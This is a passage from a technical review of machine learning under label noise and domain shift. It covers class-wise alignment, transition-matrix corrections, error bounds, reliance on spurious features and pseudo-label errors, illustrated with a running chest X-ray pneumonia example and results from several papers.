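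Matching the overall source and target distributions uses no labels in the comparison, but it misaligns classes when their frequencies differ between domains. If pneumonia makes up half the source and 70% of the target, the distributions can match only if at least 20 pneumonia cases in every 100 target X-rays are aligned with healthy source X-rays. Methods avoid this by weighting the source classes or aligning each class separately, and both approaches rely on the source labels.

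Class-wise alignment can pull target examples towards the wrong class even when most labels are right. The method represents each recorded class by a prototype, the average of its source features. In the earlier two-class example, pneumonia scores centre on −1 for healthy patients and +1 for pneumonia patients. If annotators again record 20% of pneumonia cases as healthy, a sixth of the X-rays recorded as healthy show pneumonia. The pneumonia prototype stays at +1, but the healthy one moves from −1 to −0.67, so the midpoint between them moves from 0 to 0.17.

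The method then assigns each target X-ray to the nearest prototype. A pneumonia X-ray with a score of 0.1 used to fall on the pneumonia side and now falls on the healthy side. Training moves its features, and those of similar X-rays, towards the healthy prototype. In the next round the healthy target group contains more pneumonia X-rays, so training does even less to keep the two classes apart. *Nested Graph Pseudo-Label Refinement for Noisy Label Domain Adaptation Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in data made of linked items, where wrong target labels and a model that has already overfitted the source noise make each other worse.

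With 20% symmetric noise, the prototypes move to −0.6 and +0.6. The midpoint stays at 0, so no X-ray changes sides, though the two target classes end up closer together. Averaging removes random errors but keeps systematic ones, which may be why opinions of prototypes differ. *Towards Robust Cross-domain Image Understanding with Unsupervised Noise Removal* (2021) recommends them because they are generally less noisy than single source examples, while *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that they tend to confuse classes with similar features.

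Misalignment doesn't prove that the source labels are wrong. In *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Source Label Adaptation* (2023), the source labels were correct for the source domain, but a model trained on them and a few target labels put 38.5% of the target examples of one class into a different class and only 19.8% into the right one.

Yu, Hashimoto and Ushiku (2021), in *Divergence Optimization for Noisy Universal Domain Adaptation*, tested several adaptation methods on tasks where the domains share only some classes. With 45% symmetric noise on photographs of office objects, DANCE, which loosely aligns the domains by clustering, reached 56.0% accuracy on the target domain. Training it only on source examples with low loss raised accuracy to 79.8%, so wrong labels had caused much of the error. With 45% pair noise, which gives all mislabeled examples of a class the same wrong label,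 the same change raised accuracy only from 55.4% to 56.3%. On a task with synthetic source images and real target images, with 20% symmetric noise, DANCE scored 24.3%, slightly below the 26.5% of a model with no adaptation.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robust domain adaptation with noisy and shifted label distribution*, report that pair noise also made every standard adaptation method fail on the easier of their two digit-image tasks, except for one method at the lower noise rate. They found that their own method depended heavily on keeping the classes balanced while it assigned labels to the target data.

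### Recovering the true class ratios

The 64/36 estimate can be corrected if the transition matrix $T$ is known. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the true frequencies of class $i$ in the source and target domains, and let $w_i = q_i/p_i$. Let $\tilde{w}_j$ be the corresponding ratio for recorded class $j$: its estimated share of the target divided by its share of the source labels. Yu and colleagues prove that

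$$w_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\tilde{w}_j$$

In the example, $\tilde{w}_1 = 0.64/0.40 = 1.6$ and $\tilde{w}_2 = 0.36/0.60 = 0.6$. A source X-ray that shows pneumonia has an 80% chance of being labeled "pneumonia", which gives it a weight of 1.6, and a 20% chance of being labeled "healthy", which gives it a weight of 0.6. Its average weight is 1.4. Half of the source X-rays show pneumonia, so they make up 0.5 × 1.4 = 70% of the weighted source data. The same calculation gives 30% for healthy patients.

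The recorded-class weights therefore do reproduce the target's mixture of X-rays, and the only error is reading 64/36 as a count of patients. Yu and colleagues concede that CIC, which uses such weights to match features, is in theory robust to class-conditional noise. In practice it did worse than their repair, which they attribute to the recorded classes being more alike than the true ones, so that the weights are harder to estimate from limited data. The limit on shares probably contributes too. In the 40% noise example, matching a 70/30 target requires a negative weight for one recorded class. If the method forbids negative weights, it can only close the gap by distorting the features.

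The theorem also covers generalised target shift, where the inputs within each class change as well. It assumes that some transformation of the inputs gives each class the same distribution in both domains. Matching the weighted source to the target as a whole is then enough to find that transformation. In the proof, the difference between the weighted source and the target is a sum with one term per class. Matching makes this sum zero, so if the terms can't cancel one another, each must be zero. This gives both the identity above and the match within each class.

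Two independence conditions rule out cancellation. No class's distribution may be a weighted combination of the others, and this must still hold after mixing each class's source and target distributions in any proportions. Yu and colleagues call linear independence a weak assumption, but the condition on the mixtures assumes away a case that could occur in practice. If pneumonia patients in the target domain had the features of healthy source patients, and healthy target patients had the features of source patients with pneumonia, the domains could match perfectly with every diagnosis swapped. Nobody can check for this without target labels. The proof also assumes that label errors depend only on the true class, so the identity is at best approximate for human annotators.

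To use the identity, Yu and colleagues minimise what they call a denoising loss:

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\tilde{w}_{\tilde{y}_k}\,\psi(x_k) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\psi(z_l)\right\rVert^2, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \sum_j (T^{-1})_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Here $x_k$ and $z_l$ are the features of the $m$ source and $n$ target examples, $\tilde{y}_k$ is a recorded label, and $\psi$ is the transformation that makes averages reflect the whole distribution. Training adjusts the network and the target frequencies $q_j$ together. The frequencies must be non-negative and sum to one, but the weights $\tilde{w}_i$ may be negative. A classifier then trains on the matched features with a loss that also corrects for $T$.

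On the synthetic data the repair, which they call DCIC, estimated the class ratios almost correctly even when the flip rate was close to 50%. They also tested it on two datasets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and on four photograph datasets with five shared classes, using three as the source and the fourth as the target. In each case they flipped 40% of the labels in certain classes to similar or chosen classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target domain, first with the true transition matrix and then with an estimated one. Every method used the loss correction.

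| Target data | No adaptation | CIC | DCIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS digits | 58.1 / 54.9 | 65.4 / 64.2 | 69.9 / 68.5 |
| MNIST digits | 61.0 / 60.8 | 63.4 / 62.8 | 68.8 / 66.8 |
| Caltech photographs | 85.9 / 78.6 | 86.8 / 85.7 | 91.6 / 87.3 |
| Pascal VOC photographs | 62.1 / 59.5 | 64.2 / 59.8 | 65.7 / 63.4 |
| SUN09 photographs | 59.4 / 57.1 | 60.4 / 57.7 | 61.8 / 58.9 |
| LabelMe photographs | 49.3 / 49.1 | 51.8 / 50.3 | 52.5 / 51.6 |

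When all the methods used the same matrix, DCIC did best in every row. But on three of the four photograph tasks, CIC with the true matrix did slightly better than DCIC with an estimated one. On SUN09, the model with no adaptation also did slightly better than DCIC with an estimated matrix. Knowing the matrix mattered about as much as the choice of method. The experiments didn't include a run with clean source labels, so they can't show how much of the drop in performance was due to label noise.

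In the first version of the paper, Yu and colleagues also predicted people's positions from WiFi signals. When the target data came from a different time period, DCIC located 71% to 79% of examples within three metres, against 69% to 76% for CIC. When the data came from a different device, DCIC improved the results a lot in two tests but hardly at all in the third (33.9%, against 33.5% for the best alternative). They attribute this to the linear transformation they used there, which was too simple for the change in signals.

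### When the transition matrix is wrong

Correcting with a bad estimate of the matrix can be worse than not correcting. In the 70/30 example, annotators miss 20% of pneumonia cases. An analyst who thinks they miss 10% gets 67/33, which is still closer to the truth than the uncorrected 64/36. One who thinks they miss 40% gets 80/20, which is further from the truth than 64/36.

The risk grows with the noise rate because the method inverts the matrix. For two classes with symmetric noise at rate $\rho$, the inverse contains the factor $1/(1-2\rho)$, which is 1.7 at 20% noise, 5 at 40% and 10 at 45%. Sampling errors grow by the same factor. Yu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the target frequencies improves with more data, but they hold the estimated matrix and the features fixed in the proof. The estimate therefore approaches the best one for that matrix, and an error in the matrix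 can still make it wrong.

The matrix usually has to be estimated from the noisy source data. The cited estimators need each class to have some inputs that belong to it with certainty, or a similar but weaker condition. The paper's own test was favourable because it used artificial label flips, which follow a single matrix exactly, unlike human errors.

### A bound on the target error

Han, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Domain Adaptation under Noisy Environments*, approached the problem by asking how large the target error can get. For any classifier $h$, they showed that

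$$e_{\text{target}}(h) \;\le\; e_{\text{noisy}}(h) + \left|\,d_{\text{noisy}}(h,h^*) - d_{\text{target}}(h,h^*)\right| + \lambda$$

Here $e_{\text{noisy}}(h)$ is the classifier's error against the recorded source labels. The reference classifier $h^*$ has the smallest combined error on the noisy source domain and the target domain, and $\lambda$ is that combined error. $d(h,h^*)$ is how often $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on inputs from a domain. The proof applies the triangle inequality twice. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with $h^*$ or where $h^*$ is wrong. In the source domain, the inequality limits how often $h$ and $h^*$ disagree, because they can disagree only where at least one of them differs from the recorded label.

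Wrong labels raise the source error directly. Han and colleagues say that wrong labels don't affect the disagreement gap, which involves only inputs, whereas corrupted images do. That is right for a fixed $h^*$, but wrong labels also affect which classifier $h^*$ is. Their theorem that corrupted images widen the gap assumes that the corruption is "harmful", and the conclusion mostly follows from that assumption. But blurring sharp source photographs, for example, could bring them closer to a blurry target. Both kinds of noise raise $\lambda$, and heavy noise makes the bound uninformative.

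Their experiments partly fit this division. They used 31 kinds of office object photographed in three settings, and either replaced 40% of the source labels at random or corrupted 40% of the source images with blur and speckles. With corrupted images, an adversarial alignment method called DANN averaged 69.6% accuracy on the target domains, below the 72.5% of a network with no adaptation. With corrupted labels, DANN raised accuracy from 47.5% to 57.3%. A stronger alignment method, MDD, beat the unadapted network by more than 13 points in both cases, so alignment can still help when images are corrupted. A 2023 extension by Han, Gui and colleagues, *Towards Accurate and Robust Domain Adaptation Under Multiple Noisy Environments*, added images that belong to none of the listed classes and found that the three kinds of noise affect the target error differently.

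The bound guarantees a small target error if all three terms are small. It can also help researchers decide what to work on, and Han and colleagues used it to justify filtering out suspect labels and treating corrupted images separately. Nobody can compute it in practice, though, because $\lambda$ depends on target labels. It is also very loose when labels are noisy. If 40% of the labels are replaced at random among 31 classes, about 39% end up wrong, and even a perfect classifier disagrees with them. That 39% counts once in the source error and again in $\lambda$, so the bound can't fall below about 77%. MDD's actual error under those conditions was 28%.

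The bound can rise even when the error falls. At the third hospital in the earlier example, where the scanner raises every score by 1, mislabelling 40% of the pneumonia cases raises the bound from about 54% to 68% but lowers the actual error from 26.1% to 16.3%. A bound of this kind therefore can't show whether noise and shift amplify each other or cancel.

Newer bounds address some of these limits. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) aims for quantities that developers can estimate from data. It allows for label noise by letting labels be random given the input, but it counts wrong source labels as concept shift. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) bounds the gap between source and target error under noisy labels. The main part of its bound shrinks as the number of training domains grows, provided the remaining terms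 are small. This is little help to a hospital that has only one source model to adapt.

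## How wrong labels push a model towards features that fail elsewhere

Wrong source labels can also change which features a model relies on, even when nobody tries to correct for the shift. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to walk, and the machine prints a small mark on every image. Most of the marked images show pneumonia, so a model can do well at that hospital by looking for the mark. The mark is useless at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Researchers call such a feature spurious because it predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target domain. A shadow on the lung may be harder to recognise, but it is an invariant feature because it indicates pneumonia at both hospitals.

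Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that wrong labels push models towards features like the mark, even when the errors are completely random.

### The cost of fitting each wrong label

Their argument concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Besides the invariant and spurious features, each input contains thousands of nuisance features, which are random numbers unrelated to the class, like the grain in a photograph. These outnumber the training examples, so each example has its own recognisable pattern of nuisance features. The classifier can use this pattern to memorise any example it would misclassify using its main feature alone, but doing so makes its weights larger.

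Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find the classifier that fits all the training labels with the smallest weights. Whether the model relies on the shadow or the mark therefore depends partly on how many examples it would have to memorise in each case.

Suppose there are 1,000 X-rays, and the mark matches the true diagnosis in 990 of them. With correct labels, a classifier that uses the shadow has nothing to memorise, while one that uses the mark must memorise the 10 exceptions. Now let annotators flip a random share of the labels:

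| Labels flipped | Shadow classifier memorises | Mark classifier memorises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

The shadow's advantage shrinks because of the exceptions, where the mark points to the wrong diagnosis. When an ordinary X-ray has a wrong label, both classifiers must memorise it, because the mark and the shadow agree. If the annotator records the same wrong diagnosis as the mark for an exception, only the shadow classifier has to memorise the label.

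Qiao and Low's Theorem 4.2 turns this count into a condition. If

$$\lVert w_{\text{inv}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{spu}}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

then with high probability the classifier built on the spurious feature has smaller weights overall than the one built on the invariant feature. On the left, $\lVert w_{\text{inv}}\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights that the invariant classifier puts on the invariant features, and $\lVert w_{\text{spu}}\rVert^2$ is the same for the spurious classifier and the spurious features. The left side therefore measures how much more expensive the invariant feature is to use, before any memorising. On the right, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\gamma$ the share in which the spurious feature matches the true class, $\eta$ the noise rate and $C$ the average cost of memorising one example. The product $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$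 is the last column of the table.

Suppose using the shadow takes 7 more units than using the mark, and memorising an example takes 1 unit. With clean labels, the mark classifier has to memorise 10 more examples than the shadow classifier, so the shadow takes fewer units overall. At 25% noise it has to memorise only 5 more, so the mark takes fewer. The switch happens at 15% noise. The mark classifier has no extra examples to memorise if the labels are pure chance ($\eta = 0.5$) or the mark always matches the diagnosis ($\gamma = 1$), so even a slight advantage in units then favours the mark.

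$C$ is the same for both classifiers because the nuisance patterns of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so the squared weights needed to memorise them add up. If memorising an example means reaching a fixed level of confidence on it, $C$ shrinks as the number of nuisance features grows, so a model with more of them has a lower threshold for switching to the spurious feature.

The theorem covers only two classes and random errors, and it compares a classifier that ignores the spurious feature with one that ignores the invariant feature. Qiao and Low acknowledge that a classifier using both features would have smaller weights than either. The theorem therefore gives a reason why training won't settle on the invariant feature alone, but it can't be used to predict how strongly a real model will rely on the spurious one.

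### Coloured digits and real photographs

Qiao and Low first tested the idea on simulated data with 1,000 examples, 3,000 nuisance features and a spurious feature that matched the class 99% of the time. They made the invariant and spurious features equal in number and variability. With clean labels, models trained the standard way, by minimising average loss, were almost perfect even on new examples where the spurious feature was misleading. As label noise increased, error on those examples rose much faster than on ordinary ones.

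The next experiments used coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour matches the class 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Waterbirds, a more realistic dataset, consists of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images. Results on Waterbirds are usually reported as worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and the models were tested on the style left out of training.

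The table shows accuracy in per cent at the noise rates given in the column headings.

| Method | Coloured digits, 0 / 10 / 25% | Waterbirds worst group, 0 / 10 / 25% | PACS, 10 / 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.1 / 77.8 / 39.5 | 86.7 / 61.4 / 48.8 | 82.0 / 74.5 |
| Mixup | 97.3 / 82.3 / 24.7 | 88.0 / 56.9 / 50.4 | 83.6 / 75.2 |
| GroupDRO | 97.3 / 84.5 / 48.3 | 84.9 / 61.9 / 47.7 | 82.4 / 74.7 |
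| IRM | 96.8 / 86.5 / 73.2 | 87.0 / 58.8 / 48.3 | 80.4 / 71.0 |
| V-REx | 96.7 / 84.1 / 57.8 | 87.4 / 59.2 / 46.8 | 81.4 / 73.5 |

Mixup trains on blends of pairs of images. GroupDRO focuses training on the training domain or group with the highest loss. IRM and V-REx are invariance methods, which add a penalty meant to keep only the patterns that work equally well in every training domain.

On the digits, both invariance methods held up much better than standard training, and Qiao and Low explain this by comparing the training steps. V-REx penalises differences in loss between domains. Memorising a wrong label lowers the loss only in that label's own domain. Once a domain's loss is far enough below the average, the training step for that domain reverses and the model starts to unlearn what it memorised. At a typical penalty strength of 100, a loss 0.005 below the average is enough.

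IRM has a similar effect on single examples. For one example in a two-class problem, its training step equals the ordinary step multiplied by a factor that depends on the model's confidence in the recorded label. With a penalty strength of 100, the factor is negative when that confidence is between about 50% and 78%, so training lowers it instead of raising it. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by many examples can raise the model's confidence through this range. After long training on digits with 25% noise, the invariance methods had memorised far fewer wrong labels than the other methods.

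Memorisation may not explain all of the drop on the digits. In the usual version of this dataset, the colour follows the recorded label instead of the clean one. If Qiao and Low kept that design, at 25% noise the colour predicts 85% of the recorded training labels and the digit's shape only 75%, so even a model with unlimited data would rely on colour over shape. Below 15% noise, shape is the better predictor. The fall in standard training from 97.1% to 77.8% at 10% noise is therefore better evidence for the theorem than the collapse at 25%.

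The invariance methods lost their advantage on real images. On Waterbirds with 10% noise, standard training did better than both invariance methods and only half a point worse than GroupDRO. On PACS, both invariance methods did worse than standard training at either noise rate. Mixup did worst on the digits at 25% noise and best on PACS. V-REx won on some real data, including a version of Waterbirds with two training domains instead of four groups (66.6% against 64.6% at 10% noise), but no method won consistently.

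Qiao and Low suggest several reasons:

- Networks that have already trained on ImageNet, as these had, learn a new task in fewer steps, which leaves less time to memorise. Choosing an early version of the model also helps. With 25% noise, standard training fitted 75% of the wrong labels on the digits, against 35% on the two-domain version of Waterbirds.
- The spurious feature may not be the easier one to learn. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, which may well be harder to detect than hair colour.
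- Invariance methods need training domains that differ. The share of images with a matching spurious feature differs by 10 points between the two digit domains, but by less than 2 points between the domains in the real datasets they built this way.

These reasons help to explain why the invariance methods gained nothing, but not why standard training lost 25 points on Waterbirds. Qiao and Low's figures suggest that reliance on the background wasn't the main cause. With 10% noise, standard training's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.9% to 63.6%, slightly more than its worst-group accuracy fell, so the gap between them shrank from 5.2 points to 2.2. On their two-domain version of CelebA, the gap shrank from 20.2 points to 10.8. If noise had mainly driven the models to the spurious feature, accuracy should have fallen most for the groups where that feature misleads, and the gaps should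 have widened. Qiao and Low may have missed some of this effect because they picked the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which favours models that treat the groups evenly.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly confirm that invariance methods don't reliably help on real images. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, flipped 25% of the training labels in the same way. On PACS, IRM and V-REx beat standard training by less than a point, within the variation between runs. On Office-Home, they did worse (57.6% and 59.8%, against 60.7% for standard training). Lu and Wang also divided 5,698 images of skin lesions into four domains by the patient's age. Standard training averaged 65.9% on the unseen age group, better than IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO and Mixup.

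Their evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. Maps of the regions a network relies on in a few PACS images suggest that training on noisy labels shifts its focus to less useful areas, such as a dog's body instead of its head. They also found that deeper layers fit wrong labels more readily than shallow layers do. Training a small classifier on each of several layers and combining their predictions raised accuracy on the skin images to 69.5%.

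Using knowledge from outside the training set helped more than enforcing invariance. Dai and colleagues weighted each training image by how closely its features matched a text description of its recorded class, as encoded by CLIP. A mislabelled image usually matches that description poorly, so it gets little weight and the model is less likely to memorise it. With 25% label noise, this method reached 82.1% on PACS and 65.2% on Office-Home, against 74.5% and 54.9% for standard training. Dai and colleagues also averaged the network's parameters over the course of training, which may account for some of the gain.

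*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested methods designed for spurious features. Many of these look for exceptions to the spurious pattern, such as waterbirds on land, by picking out training examples with a high loss. Mislabelled examples also have a high loss, so the methods emphasise wrong labels too. GroupDRO is given the groups in advance but still puts more weight on those with a high loss, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% as label noise rose to 30%.

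Jo and colleagues' own method gives more weight to training images that resemble the exceptions in a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. It doesn't use the loss. At 30% noise it still reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. This fits Qiao and Low's account, in which correctly labelled exceptions keep a model from relying on the background.

They also tried noise that affected only the exceptions. In the theorem, this is as harmful as the same rate of noise across the whole dataset. In the X-ray example, flipping 25% of all labels changes 250 labels and lowers the bar from 10 to 5. Flipping 25% of the exceptions' labels lowers the bar by the same amount but changes only two or three labels. If annotators flip more than half of the exceptions' labels, the bar becomes negative, and the model relies on the spurious feature even if the invariant one is equally easy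 to learn.

The exceptions in Waterbirds make up about 5% of the training images, so flipping 60% of their labels corrupts about 3% of the dataset. An earlier method corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% with 10% noise in the exceptions to 7.5% with 60% noise, when most of the neighbours' labels were also wrong. Jo and colleagues' method reached 78.3% at the same noise level. A model can therefore depend on spurious features even when the dataset's overall noise rate is low.

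Two other studies support the assumption that a model relying on a spurious feature memorises the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small share of a network's neurons. Interfering with those neurons substantially lowered accuracy on the minority groups but hardly affected the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) adapts a technique for containing the memorisation of wrong labels and reports better worst-group accuracy on photographs, X-rays and text. Both studies concern spurious features in general, so they don't show how much label noise contributes to this memorisation.

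### When a better model in one domain is worse in another

Models that are more accurate in the source domain are usually more accurate in other domains too, so a developer without target labels can compare models on source data and expect the best one there to be among the best elsewhere. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, label noise reversed this relationship. They also proved a lower bound on the damage and looked for the reversal in real images.

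Their theorem concerns a linear classifier and a shift that changes only the nuisance features. It requires three conditions:

1. The classifier gives substantial weight to some nuisance features. The size of these weights lies between a minimum $\tau$ and a maximum $M$.
2. The shift pushes against those weights. Averaged over the nuisance features, with larger weights counting for more, it moves each one by at least $\kappa$ in the direction that lowers the classifier's score.
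3. The examples the classifier gets right are close enough to its decision boundary for the shift to carry them across. With $k$ nuisance features in use, their scores are at most $\tau\kappa k$.

If the highest such score is $s$, the shift then changes the prediction with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\kappa - s/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ limits how much the shift varies from one example to the next. Suppose the classifier uses 100 nuisance features with weights of size 1, and the shift moves each by 0.25 on average with $\sigma = 1$. An example with a score of 10 changes sides with a probability of at least 67%. If the classifier uses 400 nuisance features and the score is still 10, the probability is over 99.9%.

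Label noise contributes to the first condition, because a classifier can fit wrong labels only by putting weight on nuisance features. The more wrong labels it fits, the more nuisance features it tends to use. This may do little damage on new data from the source domain, where the nuisance features raise the classifier's score about as often as they lower it.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this on satellite images. They kept five categories of building or land use and sampled the images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of category and world region, which made the region a spurious feature. They corrupted labels with a probability of 50% and used images from a later period for the out-of-domain test. They fine-tuned more than 400 models from five networks pre-trained on ImageNet, varying the width, learning rate and regularisation.

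Among models that had fitted the noisy labels perfectly, those with higher in-domain accuracy had lower out-of-domain accuracy. With clean labels, the usual positive relationship between the two accuracies held even when models fitted every label. It also held, though less strongly, for models trained on noisy labels that hadn't fitted all of them. Early stopping, stronger regularisation and narrower networks all produced such models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping. Developers choosing between models trained on noisy labels have reason to avoid those that fit every training label, since among those models the one with higher in-domain accuracy may do worse out of domain.

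When Sanyal and colleagues kept the label noise but removed the pairing of regions and categories, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy were almost unrelated. In this experiment, noise alone was therefore enough to make in-domain accuracy uninformative about out-of-domain accuracy, but the relationship became negative only when the data also contained a spurious feature. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the relationship was positive at low noise rates and negative at high ones.

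### Whether more data helps

Qiao and Low conclude that collecting more data undoes the harm from noisy labels, while Sanyal and colleagues conclude that it can make the harm worse. Both support their conclusions with simulations.

In Qiao and Low's theorem, the threshold $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)C$ grows in proportion to $n$. At 25% noise, the shadow classifier memorises 5 fewer examples than the mark classifier with 1,000 X-rays and 50 fewer with 10,000. If the shadow still takes only 7 units more to use than the mark, the model relies on the shadow again. In their simulation, more data reduced the error on both ordinary examples and exceptions, even with noisy labels.

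Sanyal and colleagues' simulation gave the opposite result for the target domain. With more data at the same noise rate, the classifier had more wrong labels to fit, so it put weight on more nuisance features and more weight on each.

The two simulations differ in what changes between the domains. In Qiao and Low's simulation, the exceptions become more common, but the nuisance features keep the same distribution. Weight on those features adds random error to each prediction but no systematic error. More data gives the model more of the correctly labelled exceptions it needs. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, the invariant feature stays the same and the nuisance features shift, so any weight the model has put on them harms its predictions in the new domain.

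Sanyal and colleagues also chose the shift after training each classifier. They moved every nuisance feature by 0.25 on average, in the direction opposite to the sign of the classifier's weight on that feature. The shift from a real scanner wouldn't depend on the model's weights. Suppose a shift of the same size moved each of the 299 nuisance features up or down without regard to the weights. If the weights were of similar size, most of the changes would cancel, and their combined effect on the classifier's output would typically be about a seventeenth as large (the square root of 299 is about 17). The shift would be at an angle of around 87° to the most harmful direction, close to the 90° at which the usual positive relationship returned in the simulation.

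A shift could still line up with the model's weights if an attacker designed it to, or if annotators made most of their mistakes on images with some feature that later changes. Sanyal and colleagues point out that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly at right angles to the weights, and with enough nuisance features even a small alignment might matter. In the satellite images, a reversal occurred even though nobody designed the shift to harm a particular model. But the evidence that more data makes things worse comes from the simulation. Lu and Wang, Dai and colleagues, and Jo and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training data in their tests.

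For a model of fixed size, the harm from random errors should shrink as the dataset grows, even under Sanyal and colleagues' shift. Once there are many more examples than features, the model can no longer fit every wrong label, and the weights on the nuisance features shrink towards zero as the errors average out. This agrees with the earlier two-class example, where random errors left the best threshold unchanged. Qiao and Low prove a similar result for standard training with unlimited data. But developers often use larger models when they have more data, and the errors may then never average out.

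## How pseudo-labels carry errors into the target domain

Pseudo-labels for the target data can contain errors from both label noise and distribution shift. Wrong source labels have biased the model that generates the pseudo-labels, and the shift has moved some target examples across the model's decision boundary. Training then uses these labels as if they were correct.

### From source labels to pseudo-labels

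The two-class X-ray example puts numbers on each step. As before, the wrong source labels raise the model's threshold from 0 to 0.805, and the target hospital's scanner lowers every score by 1. The source model then makes these mistakes on new X-rays:

| Causes present | Pneumonia cases labelled "healthy" | Healthy patients labelled "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Wrong source labels | 42.3% | 3.6% |
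| Shift | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Both | 79.0% | 0.3% |

With both causes, only 21 of every 100 pneumonia cases get the right label, so most labels in that class are wrong. If the errors fell at random within the class, then at a 42% error rate an unmistakable pneumonia image would still get the label "pneumonia" more often than not, and a model with plenty of data would learn to call it pneumonia. At 79%, even the clearest pneumonia image would usually get the label "healthy", so the model that best fits the labels would call everybody healthy, and more data would only reinforce the error.

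*When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports results for VisDA, a dataset in which a model trains on synthetic images and then has to recognise real ones. Without adaptation, the model got most images wrong in five of the twelve classes, recognising 6.3% of the knives and 8.0% of the trucks. Some adaptation methods try to repair an image's pseudo-label using the labels of similar images. But in every class, a large share of those similar images had labels that differed from the image's true class, some with high confidence.

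Pseudo-label errors also don't occur at random. In the X-ray example, a pneumonia case with a score of 2 always gets the right label and one with a score of 0.5 always gets the wrong one. The error rate for a whole class averages over these differences, so the rate at each score is more informative.

### Pseudo-labels that are almost surely wrong

Yi and colleagues derive both rates for two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves of the same width $\sigma$, when the shift moves every input by the same amount. If the source model is the best one for its own domain, its error on the target data is, in a simplified notation,

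$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D/2-|s|}{\sigma}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D/2+|s|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the class means, $s$ is the part of the shift along the line joining them, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A shift at right angles to that line adds no errors. In the X-ray example $D=2$ and $s=-1$, which gives half of 50% plus half of 2.3%, or 26.1%.

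The formula assumes clean source labels, but in one dimension it can easily account for wrong ones. A threshold that is 0.805 too high has the same effect as a further drop of 0.805 in the scores. Setting $s=-1.805$ gives the earlier 39.6% for both causes combined, and $s=0.195$ gives the earlier 16.3% for a scanner that raises scores by 1.

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the rate for individual inputs. It identifies a region of the target domain in which the source model's label is wrong with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. The region exists whenever

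$$\alpha > \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the shift along the line between the class means, as a fraction of the distance between them, and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. This is unbounded noise. Human annotators are usually assumed to be right more often than wrong about any given image, and methods for noisy labels rely on that.

At the hospital whose scanner raises scores by 1, healthy scores centre on 0 and pneumonia scores on 2, but the model still uses the source threshold of 0. It therefore labels an X-ray with a score of 0.5 as pneumonia. Healthy patients are $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to have that score as pneumonia patients, so the label is wrong 73% of the time. Just above 0, it is wrong 88% of the time. Every X-ray scoring between 0 and 1, about 24% of the total, has a label that is more likely wrong than right. If the scanner raised scores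 by 2.3, labels just above the threshold would be wrong 99% of the time.

Wrong source labels enlarge this region when they push the threshold the same way as the shift. When the scanner lowers scores by 1, a clean threshold gives unreliable labels to the 24% of X-rays that score between −1 and 0. The noisy threshold extends this range to 0.805, which covers 39% of the X-rays, and labels just below the threshold are then wrong 97% of the time. Relabeling the X-rays with the same model wouldn't help, because it would give the same labels. Losses designed to tolerate wrong labels don't help either, because they assume bounded noise. Yi and colleagues prove that these losses end up fitting the wrong labels in this region.

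The theorem's condition looks very easy to meet. With 1,000 dimensions and $\delta = 0.01$, a shift of half a percent of the distance between the classes is enough. But the theorem guarantees only that the region contains some point, not that any patients are in it. The formula for the region applies when the class means differ by $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and the region then stays within $\sigma\sqrt{d}/2$ of a class's new centre. In 100 dimensions that is 5σ, whereas nearly all the examples of a class lie about 10σ from its centre. The real set of near-certain errors is larger than this region and grows with the shift, but when the classes are this far apart, a tiny shift would mislabel almost nobody. The theorem shows that unbounded noise can occur, but figures like those for knives and trucks are better evidence that it is common.

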